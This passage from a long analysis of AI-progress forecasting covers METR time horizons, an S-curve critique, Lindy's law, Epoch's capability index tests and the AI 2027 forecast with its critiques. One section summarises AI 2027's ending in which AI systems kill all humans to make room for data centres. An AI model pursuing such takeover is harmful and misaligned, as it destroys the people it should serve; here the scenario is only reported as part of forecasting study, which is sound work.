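Opus 4.6 is harder to reconcile with the S-curve. Its horizon of 719 minutes is about 3.6 times the ceiling, and even the lower end of its interval, 318 minutes, is above it. The comparison is slightly unfair because Ge and colleagues used values from the original tasks. If the ceiling rose by 55%, as GPT-5's horizon did on the enlarged collection, it would be about 310 minutes. That roughly matches METR's lowest alternative estimate for Opus 4.6, which leaves out all public tasks and adjusts for errors in task lengths. The S-curve is therefore consistent with Opus 4.6 only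 if nearly every doubtful choice is made in the curve's favour.

The inflection comes early largely because Ge and colleagues chose the curve that minimised the squared error in minutes. If a curve misses both GPT-4 (5.4 minutes) and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (173 minutes) by 20%, the errors are about 1 minute and 35 minutes. After squaring, the newer model's error counts about a thousand times as much. The fit therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models, and the years of growth from seconds to minutes hardly affect it.

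METR minimises squared errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so a 20% miss counts the same for any model. This suits the data better than a fit in minutes, which gives the most weight to the values with the widest margins of error. The uncertainty in a horizon is roughly proportional to its size, often a factor of two in each direction. An error of 35 minutes would be enormous for GPT-4 but is well within the uncertainty for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

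Ge and colleagues report a mean squared error of 27 for their S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential. They acknowledge that this comparison is unfair. METR did not choose its curve to minimise errors in minutes, the S-curve has an extra parameter, and both curves were scored on the data they were fitted to.

METR did not use a logistic curve because it saw no sign of slowing, and without slowing the data barely constrain the ceiling. For the same reason, nobody can rule out a later plateau. The new measurements count against a ceiling near 200 minutes, but an S-curve with a ceiling of 2,000 hours would fit them about as well as an exponential.

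Ge and colleagues say they wanted to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are, not to produce a rigorous forecast, and they consider continued exponential growth plausible. Their abstract makes a stronger claim, that the data do not support exponential growth even in the short term. Opus 4.6's time horizon undermines that claim, but people have drawn very different curves through the same 15 points, which supports the point about fragility.

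### Base ability multiplied by reasoning

The preprint's second model gives a cause for the trend, so it deserves more attention than the single S-curve. Ge and colleagues suggest that scaling up data and model size drove the earlier growth, and that reasoning then took over as those gains ran out. They write the horizon of a model released on date d as:

h = γ₁ × b(d) × [1 + γ₂ × r(d)]

Here b is the base model's ability and r is the contribution of reasoning, which counts only for reasoning models. Both are S-curves, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. In the fit, base ability reaches its inflection point on 21 November 2024, shortly after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and the contribution of reasoning reaches its inflection point on 6 June 2026.

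They also prove a result about a simplified version, in which several equal S-curves with evenly spaced inflections multiply together. Suppose there are three curves, and each doubles every year while it is far below its ceiling. The product grows eightfold a year at first, fourfold once one curve has levelled off, and twofold once two have. It stops growing when the last curve levels off. Only a new technology, with its own S-curve, can restore the earlier rate.

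In this simplified version, growth slows step by step, whereas METR's doubling times have shortened since 2024. The fitted version can produce faster growth because its reasoning term switches on only when reasoning models appear. Ge and colleagues accept that multiplying the two abilities is an assumption that needs much more testing.

The researchers' table of errors does little to support their model. The version with S-curves has a mean squared error of 204, while a version in which both parts grow exponentially has one of 2,875, and they take this as evidence for S-curves. But the exponential version becomes METR's ordinary exponential when the reasoning term is set to zero, and METR's curve has an error of only 340. The exponential version would therefore have an error of at most 340 if it were fitted to minimize this measure. The researchers instead fitted both versions to passes and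 failures on individual tasks, and the error of 2,875 mostly reflects that choice.

The multiplicative model and METR's trend give similar forecasts until about July 2026, after which the model's forecast levels off. Opus 4.6 is therefore much weaker evidence against this model than against the single S-curve. The dispute depends on whether another advance as large as reasoning will arrive in time, which Ge and colleagues say cannot be determined from data on past horizons.

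### Lindy's law

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replied in May 2026. He put the preprint first in a list of premature forecasts that an exponential would level off, ahead of the IEA's solar projections, and pointed out that the next model was far above the S-curve. He did not discuss the preprint's caveats. But the preprint had called for later data to decide which curve forecast better, so judging the S-curve by the next model was fair.

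Alexander argues that anyone who predicts a plateau without a model of what drives AI progress should start from Lindy's law. The law's usual justification is that an observer comes across a trend at a random point in its life. If the trend has lasted t years, the chance that it lasts at least s more is:

P = t / (t + s)

This follows because the share of its life that has already passed is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and the trend lasts s more years only if that share is less than t/(t + s). Counting from 2019, the AI trend had lasted seven years. The chance that it would continue for two more was 7/9, or 78%, so the chance that it would end within two was 1 − 7/9, or 22%. It had an even chance of lasting another seven. (Alexander calls seven years the average, but only the median is seven. The mean is infinite under this formula.)

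The 22% chance of a break within two years does not depend much on the exact formula. If trends broke at a constant rate of once every seven years, regardless of their age, the chance would be 25%. The two formulas differ more over 14 years, for which Lindy's law gives a 67% chance of a break and the constant rate gives 86%.

The choice of starting date matters more, because Alexander's rule counts the time since the trend last changed shape. METR's figures suggest that this happened around 2024. If so, the faster trend was a little over two years old in May 2026, which raises the chance of another change within two years to about 46%. The rule therefore gives very different answers depending on whether one trusts the seven-month trend or the three-month trend.

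The 22% and 46% are probabilities that the faster trend will end, whether in a plateau, a return to seven-month doubling or a further acceleration. To estimate the chance of a plateau, a forecaster has to divide either figure among these outcomes, and Lindy's law provides no way to do that.

The assumption that observers arrive at a random point in the trend is also doubtful. People began to argue about this chart when growth had become conspicuous and expensive, which may be later in a trend's life than average. They also know something about its causes, since they know roughly what data centres cost and how fast companies are building them. Alexander accepts this and offers the law only as a default for people who distrust models of those causes. He also admits that he does not know what the law's probability distribution would mean for AI.

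### Above 16 hours

METR can no longer reliably measure the newer time horizons that should by now have shown who was right, because its tasks have become too easy. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model often fails. Its collection has no task longer than 30 hours, and METR considered it nearly saturated by the time of its February 2026 progress report. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, it warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable. Three of the four rules in the table of forecasts for November 2026 give values above that limit.

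Even the 12 hours for Opus 4.6 depend heavily on choices in the analysis, as METR's own checks found.

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 11 h 59 min |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as solved | about 9 h |
| Adjust for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Leave out the public tasks | 7 h 11 min |
| Leave out the public tasks and adjust for errors | 5 h 20 min |

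The second row is odd because giving the model a better record shortens its 50% horizon. A few failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it falls to 50% at longer task lengths, where there are hardly any tasks to constrain it. Without those failures, the curve is steeper, so the 50% horizon shrinks while the 80% horizon almost doubles.

The adjustment for task lengths is needed because the length estimates are noisy, so the tasks that appear longest are likely to be ones whose length METR overestimated. METR is very unsure how large this effect is, but finds that it makes little difference for models before Opus 4.5. Removing the public tasks matters because Opus 4.6 did especially well on a handful of optimisation problems among them. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

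The doubling time is more reliable than any single horizon, because if all the human times are wrong by the same factor, the trend line moves up or down but keeps its slope. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and for people's failed attempts, the horizons changed by a factor of up to 2.3, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger professionals, the error would grow with task length and change the slope, but this possible bias remains untested.

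A steady doubling of the horizon may not reflect steady progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI systems. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

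Leading models crossed the easy stretch as their time horizon rose from 3.5 minutes (GPT-4) to 60 minutes (Claude 3.7 Sonnet). That may explain some of the fast growth since 2023, but it can't explain the rise from 60 to 719 minutes over the following year, which was entirely on the harder stretch. The time horizon doubled about every 97 days during that time.

### New tasks and other evidence of acceleration

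METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concludes that abilities useful for AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. The new tasks are much longer and more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on work that calls for judgement. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

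This makes a general plateau in 2025 look even less likely, but it also limits what the trend can predict. Developers can train models on programming and mathematics by checking answers automatically. They can't automatically check whether a research direction is good, so an exponential trend on checkable tasks may not carry over to choosing one.

A different measure suggests further acceleration. From August to October 2026, METR examined internal data at Anthropic. It estimated that by October the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though it was very unsure of that share.

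Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The estimate is based on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, not on time horizons, and METR warns that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. It also covers only one company, which was partly catching up with its rivals. The forecast *AI 2027* assumed that doubling times would keep shrinking. Epoch AI has tested eight curves for signs of acceleration. METR's horizons up to early 2026 are too few and too noisy to show whether doubling times changed once or are still getting shorter.

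Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that real research is far messier than METR's tasks. He estimates that AI agents succeed 80% of the time on real research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations of METR's chart give lengths 33 times greater for OpenAI and 41 times greater for Google. He finds that the 80% horizon at OpenAI is growing much more slowly than in those extrapolations.

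OpenAI's figures suggest that part of this disagreement comes from the choice of an 80% success threshold. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Applying METR's formula to these two groups, treated as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, gives a 50% horizon that rises from about 50 minutes to 133, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, because the curve of success against task length became shallower.

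This calculation is rough because it uses only two groups of tasks, and the 80% values lie far outside the range of the data. But it shows how the same agents can improve at close to METR's pace on the 50% horizon and hardly at all on the 80% horizon. A company that needs an agent to work reliably without supervision would care more about the 80% horizon, while one whose staff can quickly check and discard failures could already benefit from the rise at 50%.

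## Epoch's test of eight curves for an acceleration in AI progress

METR measures time horizons on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the horizons' faster growth since 2024 could be limited to those fields. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is broader, combining scores from 41 benchmarks into one number for each model, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. In April 2026, Epoch AI used the ECI and three other measures to test whether AI progress had sped up and which of eight curves would have forecast it best.

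### One scale for many benchmarks

The ECI uses item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who had taken different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of a model with capability C on a benchmark with difficulty D and slope α:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's ECI. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope sets how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using only the benchmark scores. It doesn't use release dates, so the method doesn't assume any trend over time.

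Models tested on two benchmarks make it possible to put both benchmarks on the same capability scale. Suppose both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1. On the easier one, model X scores 50% and model Y scores 73%, which puts Y 10 points above X on that scale. On the harder one, Y scores 27% and model Z scores 50%, which puts Z 10 points above Y. Z is therefore 20 points above X, even if X and Z were never tested on the same benchmark.

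The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. Other scores shift a little whenever new results come in. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, for example, scored 154.0 in one edition and 153.1 in a later one.

The next table shows expected scores on two benchmarks of equal difficulty (145.4) but different slopes. WeirdML, which tests whether models can write machine-learning code for unusual problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21.

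| ECI | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Each five-point rise in the ECI multiplies the odds of success by about 1.5 on WeirdML and nearly 3 on ARC-AGI. A linear rise in the ECI therefore produces an S-curve on every benchmark.

It also produces exponential growth in the time horizon. When Epoch AI launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's horizon, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. At that rate, a ten-point gain would take a model from 5-minute to 20-minute tasks, or from 5-hour to 20-hour tasks. The two gains are equal on the ECI, but an employer would probably value them very differently.

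A single number also doesn't show what each model is good at. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), who introduced the method behind the index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found that some of Anthropic's models scored higher on SWE-bench Verified than their overall capability predicted, and lower on GeoBench, which uses images.

### The eight candidates

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks and an index based on WeirdML. It fits eight curves to each measure. In the curves' formulas, t is time and the other letters are constants.

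| Curve | Formula | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| One line | a + bt | A constant rate |
| Two lines | a + bt, fitted separately to reasoning models and the rest | A possible jump and a new rate |
| Broken line | One line, or two if a break improves the fit enough | A change of rate at a date estimated from the data |
| Line with a logarithmic term | a + t(b + c ln t) | A slow acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | A rate that rises by the same amount each year |
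| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | A rate that rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | A rate that grows by the same factor each year |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | An infinite value at date t₀ |

Because the curves are fitted to the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a straight line means that the horizon doubles at a steady rate, and an exponential means that its doubling time keeps getting shorter.

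A flexible curve can fit past data well and still forecast badly, so Epoch AI scored the curves on data it had not used to fit them. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured how far the curve's forecasts were off for later models. It then added one more data point and repeated the process. Before seeing the results, the researchers chose the errors on forecasts up to six months ahead as their main test. They also checked forecasts up to a year ahead.

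Epoch repeated the analysis with four versions of the data. One contained only models that set a new record, and another contained the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two used daily values, partly so that periods with many releases would not get extra weight. The broad conclusions were the same each time.

### Two lines and their close rivals

Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best forecasts on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Using data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI estimates that the best reasoning models gained 14 points a year on the ECI, compared with 6 for the best non-reasoning models.

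Several accelerating curves did nearly as well on each measure, so the study could not determine a precise growth rate. Six months is too short to tell them apart. For example, one forecast might have a constant rate of 15 points a year, and another a rate that starts at 15 and rises by 3.5 each year, roughly the pace at which it rose between 2023 and 2025. These forecasts differ by 0.4 points after six months and by 16 after three years. The 90% interval for a single leading model's ECI is typically four to six points wide, so the six-month difference would be undetectable. The study is therefore good evidence that progress sped up, but weak evidence about whether it is still speeding up.

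Testing on unseen data also doesn't correct for hindsight in choosing which curves to test. The two-line model depends on sorting AI models into reasoning and non-reasoning ones, which hardly anyone would have proposed at the start of 2024.

On WeirdML, a single straight line did best, with no sign of acceleration. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and doesn't let them use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their recent training on such restricted conditions. Alternatively, WeirdML may have too little history to show an acceleration, since it covers only about a year before reasoning models.

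The three measures that accelerated are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers can be checked automatically. This suits reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding correct answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. The measures also overlap, since FrontierMath counts towards both the ECI and the mathematics index, so they support a general acceleration less strongly than three unrelated tests would.

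### A break dated before its supposed cause

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fitted a broken line to the ECI and found that its growth rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year on 8 April 2024. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September, more than three weeks after the end of the 90% interval for the date of the break.

The method may have put the break too early. It required the two parts of the line to meet, so the line could not jump suddenly and had to steepen earlier instead. In Epoch AI's newer fit, the line for reasoning models starts 4.7 points above the other line on 12 September 2024. If both lines are extended backwards, they cross in early February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning model.

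But progress in non-reasoning models may also have sped up. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and the best non-reasoning model of February 2024, Claude 3 Opus, scored 126.5. A year later, GPT-4.5, also a non-reasoning model, scored 137.6. Their average gain of 6 points a year therefore combines a flat year with an 11-point gain the next year. GPT-4's interval runs from 121 to 130, so the flat year could partly be noise. If the flat year was real, reasoning models explain only some of the acceleration. Epoch AI notes in its April study that developers also began to use much more reinforcement learning, and more computation per answer, around the same time.

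The evidence for a break on the ECI alone is moderate. Epoch AI fitted the broken line to only 17 record-setting models. When it resampled the data 2,000 times, the broken line beat a single line 90% of the time on one standard criterion and about 80% on a stricter one. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* objects that the standard index goes back only to GPT-4, which leaves little earlier history for comparison. Epoch AI had added older models for its analysis of the break, but their scores are very uncertain, with an interval for GPT-3.5 that runs from 104 to 122.

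### The same forecast from both sides of the break

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its ECI was 167. The table shows the ECI that a straight-line forecast would have given for that date, from starting points before and after reasoning models arrived.

| Starting point | Points added per year | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024: 130 | 8.3 | 148 | 19 too low |
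| GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025: 155.1 | 8.3 | 161 | 6 too low |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025: 155.1 | 15.5 | 166 | 1 too low |

A linear forecast failed across the break but worked after it. The 19-point error is more than two years of progress at the earlier rate. If five points still equal one doubling of the time horizon, the error is a factor of about 14 in the time horizon.

The forecast's success after the break does not depend on later revisions to the scores. In the edition available at the end of 2025, the best model was Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 154.0 in November. Adding 15.5 points a year to that score also gives 166. But the forecast covered only about nine months, and a gently accelerating curve would have done about as well.

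Progress can seem to slow for a while even when the trend line is correct. Between 9 June and 1 September 2026, no model beat the score of 162.5 set by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, while Epoch AI's trend line rose to 165. Those 12 weeks alone might have suggested a slowdown. The line's value for 3 September was 165.3, with a 90% range of 162 to 171 for the next record, and Astra scored slightly above the middle of that range.

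The line reaches 169.9 at the end of 2026, with a range of 166 to 176. In March 2026, traders on the play-money site Manifold considered 170 to 175 the most likely range for the year's highest score, at 29%, according to Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*

### Whether anyone could have called it in time

Ho and colleagues tried a straight-line forecast from the start of September 2024 and found that it would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress. They deliberately chose the worst possible date, just before the first reasoning models. At a rate of 8.3 points a year, the underestimate seems more than slight. Starting from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 130, that rate gives 139 by August 2025, when GPT-5 scored 150.

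The change would have become clear gradually as later scores came in. O1-mini's 136.6 in September 2024 was 4 points above the line for non-reasoning models, which could have been a one-off jump. If growth had then returned to 8.3 points a year, the best score in mid-December would have been about 139, but o1 reached 142.7. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had raised the best score by only 2 points by the end of March 2025, close to the old rate. In April, o3 scored 147.1, compared with the 141.5 forecast from a single jump. By then, about seven months after o1-mini, a steeper slope was a better explanation than a one-off jump.

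Forecasters at the time did not have these numbers because Epoch AI had not yet created the index. They would also have needed enough benchmark results to place each new model on it reliably.

Ho and colleagues tested an automatic warning method on simulated data. With realistic noise, it detected a doubling of the rate of progress within two to three months. However, it raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations without an acceleration. If one simulation in ten contained a real doubling and the method detected every one, only about 23% of its alarms would be real. The researchers recommend using it alongside other evidence to decide when to investigate further.

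When applied to the actual data up to late 2025, the method estimated that progress had become 1.95 times as fast. The threshold for an alarm was 2, so the method would have missed the break it was designed to detect. A lower threshold would have caught this break but also caused more false alarms.

The other way to identify the break early was to evaluate the new method itself. Reasoning models could use extra computation to get higher scores, so forecasters had reason to expect further gains before they appeared in the trend. A forecaster using this approach could have predicted a steeper slope in September 2024, but would also have had to decide which other promising methods to ignore.

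## AI 2027: a faster-than-exponential forecast told as a story

Epoch AI's tests show that AI progress sped up in 2024, but not whether it is still speeding up. The best-known forecast of further acceleration is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. It consists of a month-by-month story and the quantitative models behind the story's dates.

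In the story, AI agents get better at programming until an American company has a "superhuman coder" in March 2027. The company uses it for AI research, and each generation of systems helps build a better one. Superintelligence arrives by the end of the year, while the United States and China race each other. In one of the two endings, AI systems kill all humans by mid-2030 to make room for more solar panels and data centres, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*.

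Kokotajlo wrote a similar story in 2021, a blog post describing the next five years of AI. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander says Kokotajlo got nearly all of it right. American limits on chip exports to China and AI victories at Diplomacy came earlier than he predicted, and the rise in AI propaganda he predicted did not happen. Alexander helped write AI 2027, and people remember a 2021 forecast like this one because it did well, but it is still better evidence than most forecasters can offer.

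### Two models behind the dates

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when a leading company will have a superhuman coder. It defines this as a system that finishes coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 copies of the system for each of its research engineers, using 5% of its computing power.

AI 2027's simpler model extends METR's time-horizon trend, starting from a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success in March 2025, with a first doubling time of about 4.5 months. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about a month and a half of work. Lifland's central estimate was ten years of work, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. He set it high because METR's tasks are tidier than real projects, so a system that can do a month's work on the tests might fail at a month's work in a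 company.

The second model starts from the date when AI systems match the best humans on RE-Bench and adds time for each ability that the benchmark leaves out. Lifland's central estimates for these gaps add up to about 42 months of progress at the 2024 rate, and those of forecasters from the company FutureSearch add up to about 75. They disagreed most about work that lacks automatic feedback such as unit tests, for which Lifland allowed 6 months and FutureSearch 18.

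| Median year of the first superhuman coder, April 2025 | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon model | 2027 | 2027 | none |
| RE-Bench and gaps | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| Overall judgement | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

The story is faster than most of these medians because it follows the most likely year. When a distribution has a long tail of late dates, its peak comes before its median. Someone can therefore consider 2027 the most likely year and still think a later date is more likely than not. Many readers missed this, and the authors added a clarification to the website in November 2025.

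### How much depends on ten per cent

Lifland gave a 45% chance that the horizon would grow exponentially, a 45% chance that it would grow superexponentially, and a 10% chance that it would slow down. These estimates don't account for AI helping with AI research. In the superexponential case, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

The main argument for shrinking doubling times is that each doubling of task length may require fewer new skills than the last. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialised knowledge, while going from one-month to two-month tasks mostly takes more of the same planning, dividing up work and catching mistakes, which an agent can reuse throughout a project once it learns how. Another argument is that if a future system beats people at tasks of every length, its horizon is infinite, which steady doubling can never reach.

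If the first doubling takes 4 months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the last, the second takes 3.6 months, the third 3.24, and so on. Any number of doublings will then take no longer in total than the first doubling time divided by the shrinkage, or 4/0.1 = 40 months.

The table shows how long it takes to get from 15 minutes to Jurkovic's requirement, about 10 doublings away, and to Lifland's, about 16 away. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, every figure would be an eighth longer.

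| Each doubling takes | A month and a half of work | Ten years of work | Any length at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% less time | 26 months | 33 months | 40 months |
| 5% less time | 32 months | 45 months | 80 months |
| The same time | 40 months | 65 months | never |
| 10% more time | 63 months | 149 months | never |

In a projection starting from March 2025, AI reaches ten-year tasks in December 2027 if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, in December 2028 if each takes 5% less, and in August 2030 if the doubling time stays constant. Shrinking doubling times also make the choice of required horizon matter much less. Jurkovic and Lifland disagreed about the necessary horizon by a factor of more than 80, which moves the forecast date by 26 months under steady doubling but by only 7 months if each doubling takes 10% less time.

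Early measurements provide little evidence about which row is right. A horizon that started at 15 minutes in late February 2025 and first doubled in 4.5 months would reach roughly 100 minutes by early February 2026 if each doubling took 10% less time than the last, and roughly 85 minutes if the doubling time stayed constant. Under METR's original seven-month trend, it would reach 46 minutes. The measured value for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 70 minutes, between the slow trend and the two fast ones, though METR had changed its tasks in the meantime. This is some evidence that the horizon is doubling faster than METR's long-run trend, but almost none about whether the doubling time is shrinking.

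### AI research that speeds itself up

The second source of acceleration is AI's contribution to AI research. Lifland and Jurkovic assume that in 2024 half of all progress came from better algorithms and half from more computing power. AI speeds up only the algorithmic half, so if it makes algorithmic research m times as fast, overall progress runs at about (m + 1)/2 times its normal rate. Lifland's central estimate was that a superhuman coder would make m about 8.5, which gives overall progress of about 4.75 times the normal rate.

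Because the models apply this speed-up in every case, even their "exponential" case is faster than exponential in calendar time. The code also miscalculated m for the years before the superhuman coder arrives. Lifland had meant to interpolate the extra speed, which rises from 0.1 to 7.5, but the code interpolated the whole multiplier, from 1.1 to 8.5. At the halfway point, the code gave 3.06 instead of 1.87. Correcting the mistake made the median date about nine months later.

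Lifland had already made a larger correction in May 2025. His first version did not properly account for diminishing returns, where each advance takes more research effort than the last. Fixing this made the time-horizon model's median forecast 13 months later.

### titotal's critique

In June 2025 the pseudonymous blogger titotal published a long critique of the models. The forecasters replied late that year in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* and paid titotal $500 for finding errors.

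One objection concerned the shape of the curve. The date on which the horizon becomes infinite depends only on the first doubling time and the rate of shrinkage, not on how capable AI is today. If the horizon in March 2025 had been 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, or 60 billion times shorter, AI would still reach ten-year tasks within 40 months by the same calculation, only seven months later than from the 15-minute starting point.

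The forecasters replied that a lower starting point should come with a longer first doubling, because the doubling time depends on the level of ability, not the date. That reply is consistent, since a system at 15 nanoseconds would be about 36 doublings further back and its first doubling would take more than 14 years. But it also requires a forecaster to know where AI is on the curve today, which they can't tell from a short, noisy record.

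The critique also showed that the superexponential model, when run backwards, fitted METR's earlier measurements poorly and implied that researchers in earlier years had worked more slowly than they would have without AI. The forecasters traced both problems largely to the interpolation mistake. After the correction, the superexponential curve fits the record much better, and the exponential curve fits the earliest points worse. The forecasters admit that the good fit was luck, since they had not checked it before publishing.

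Both sides agree that many different curves fit the existing time horizons and lead to very different futures. For titotal, this is a reason not to base life decisions on such a model. The forecasters answer that people have to make decisions anyway, such as whether to start law school, and that intuition with a model is better than intuition alone. That supports making a model, but giving one particular curve a 45% weight has to be justified by the argument about skills.

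That argument is hard to test. Lifland tried by first estimating how difficult successive doublings should be, then working out the curve from those estimates. The results implied that the curve accelerates too much at short horizons. He expects substantial acceleration only once tasks take weeks or months, which METR can't yet measure. The forecasters nevertheless concluded that they should have given superexponential growth a probability above 45%.

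Some of the criticism concerned a widely shared graph of the AI 2027 trend, which did not come from either model. Its caption described doublings that get 15% easier each time, compared with 10% in the models, and because of another coding error the line did not match the caption. The forecasters apologised but pointed out that the line was too high for 2025, so the new measurements they compared with it would have looked more favourable beside their real model.

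### Dates that moved back and then forward

Together, the corrections and improvements moved Lifland's median in the time-horizon model from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The new median was well within the original 80% range of 2025 to 2039. But it had moved 27 months with almost no new evidence about AI, which shows how much the first date depended on choices in the model.

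At the end of 2025 the project replaced both models. The new version drops RE-Bench, and its central estimate is that each doubling takes 8% less time than the one before, instead of 10%. The Irish Examiner reported that the new version forecast autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence around 2034.

Three months later the forecast had shortened again. Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount, according to the AI Futures Project. This milestone differs slightly from the superhuman coder. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Reasons for the change included METR's enlarged task set and results from newly tested models.

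In a discussion of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one of the forecasters said that an obviously superexponential time-horizon trend would make the dates much earlier. He added that a solid trend in how much AI speeds up programmers would be a better basis for forecasts than time horizons. The August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), introduced this speed-up and AI companies' revenue as additional ways to set the model's scale. It treats the share of coding tasks that AI can automate as an S-curve, a shape that usually represents a coming plateau. Because the curve's ceiling is above 100%, it reaches full automation while still rising.

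The AI Futures Project's feed also lists a post dated 10 November 2026 titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". If the title reflects the group's central forecast, its dates moved several years later and then back again within about 19 months.

### One path or several

People who practise foresight, the structured study of several possible futures, object to AI 2027's format as well as its numbers. Future Scouting's *The methodological limits of the AI 2027 forecast* argues that a scenario exercise should cover a broad range of outcomes, including gradual and undramatic ones, instead of focusing on an extreme case. AI 2027's two endings do not meet this objection, because both follow the same rapid path to the superhuman coder. An official who plans around them does not prepare for slow progress.

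Future Scouting also repeats a calculation by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. If each of eight conditions for the story has a 5% chance, the chance of all eight is about 4 in 100 billion. This assumes the conditions are independent, but they are not. For example, a superhuman coder would make rapid progress in AI research much more likely. If each condition had an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all eight would be about 17%. The tiny figure comes almost entirely from the choice of 5%, and it applies to the whole story, not just the arrival of superhuman coders.

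The forecasters compare their story to a war game about Taiwan, which leaves officers better prepared and less surprised, though nobody expects it to predict the course of a war. The forecasters call precise prediction an "impossible task" and say they want many such stories. They ran a contest to encourage others, and titotal responded with a scenario called "Slopworld". By August 2026 the group had also released a newer project, AI 2040, according to AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026).

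The comparison to war games only partly answers Future Scouting's criticism. Military planners run a war game many times with different moves, whereas most readers of AI 2027 saw one path, with dates and a supporting model. But people can check a story this specific, which is an advantage over a looser set of scenarios.

### About 65% of the story's pace

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at roughly 65% of the story's pace. In the story, the superhuman coder arrives 23 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would arrive after 35 months, in March 2028. If progress had instead returned to the story's pace at the start of 2026, the delay would have stayed at about three months.

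The average combines very different results. The measure of how much AI speeds up programmers scored 17%. One of the graders explained in a reply on Second Thoughts that the score was low mostly because the group had changed its mind about the starting point. The graders compared their best guess for February 2026 with their uncorrected estimate from April 2025. The AI Futures Project explains that the earlier estimate was too high because it predated a METR study that found AI tools slowed some programmers down.

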